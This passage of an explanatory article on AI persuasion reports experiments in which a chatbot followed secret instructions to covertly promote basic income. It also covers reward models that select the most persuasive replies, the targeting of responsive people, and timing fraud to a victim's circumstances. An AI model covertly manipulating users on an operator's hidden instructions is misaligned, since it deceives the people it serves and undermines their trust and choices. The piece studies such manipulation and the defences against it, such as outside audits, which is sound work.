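The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had chosen it as a subject related to work, money and AI. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants in the covert group never encountered it. When the subject came up, the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words per conversation in the covert group, compared with 212 in the open group.

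Even among people who had at least one persuasive conversation because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so scarcity wasn't the whole explanation. The comparison somewhat favors open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many covert remarks were days or weeks old. The covert effect was 0.099 for people who had given the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them within a day of the final survey, but they may have differed from other participants in other ways.

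Velez and colleagues also tried to predict who would be exposed most. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the secret instructions switched on and counted how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. The top third by this count later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third. But their opinions moved no further, so predicting exposure didn't identify who would change their mind.

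Raters in Wu's experiment mostly failed to notice when someone swapped their choices, but users in the covert group showed some suspicion of the chatbot. On average, they rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could have its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but it would risk losing more users. Outside auditors could also look for the change by sending the chatbot the same questions over time.

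The experiment is good evidence about one restrained instruction on one topic. A company could instead train a model specifically to persuade, or try to influence a choice that people often bring to an assistant, such as which laptop to buy. If the user had just asked for a recommendation, the chatbot wouldn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up.

### Where predicting an individual does help

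The most useful prediction for a manipulator is how someone will respond to an attempt to influence them. Suppose the canteen manager has 100 soup vouchers and 1,000 customers. A voucher raises the chance of buying soup by 20 percentage points for half the customers and has no effect on the rest. Handing out the vouchers at random would sell about 10 extra bowls, and giving them only to responsive customers would sell about 20. Giving them to the customers most likely to buy soup might sell no extra bowls, if they would all have bought soup anyway.

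Past purchases alone don't reveal who is responsive, because the manager never sees what a customer who got a voucher would have done without it. The manager has to give vouchers to a random selection of people and look for patterns in who responds. This takes a lot of data, but the manager doesn't need an accurate prediction for each customer, only a list that does better than a random one.

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and used the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive, and the leading models of the time about 0.6 points. Predicting a reply's effect therefore helped the chatbot choose what to say, but adding the person's profile to the prediction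 helped little more.

Individual prediction also helps with timing. The 2020 system used such predictions to place unwanted rewards where nobody would find them. A fraudster who knows that someone is waiting for a parcel can send a fake delivery notice that day, when it will seem most plausible. The political experiments mostly tested demographics and opinions, so their small effects are weak evidence about how well someone could manipulate a victim by knowing their calendar, messages and debts.

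Unpredictability gives the most protection when the manipulator needs one particular decision from one particular person, such as an official's signature on a contract. A 5-point shift that would be valuable across 10,000 customers is worth little here. But a manipulator who can try repeatedly doesn't need to succeed every time. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97 percent. The official's main protection is then the chance of noticing an attempt, reporting it and refusing to deal with that person again.
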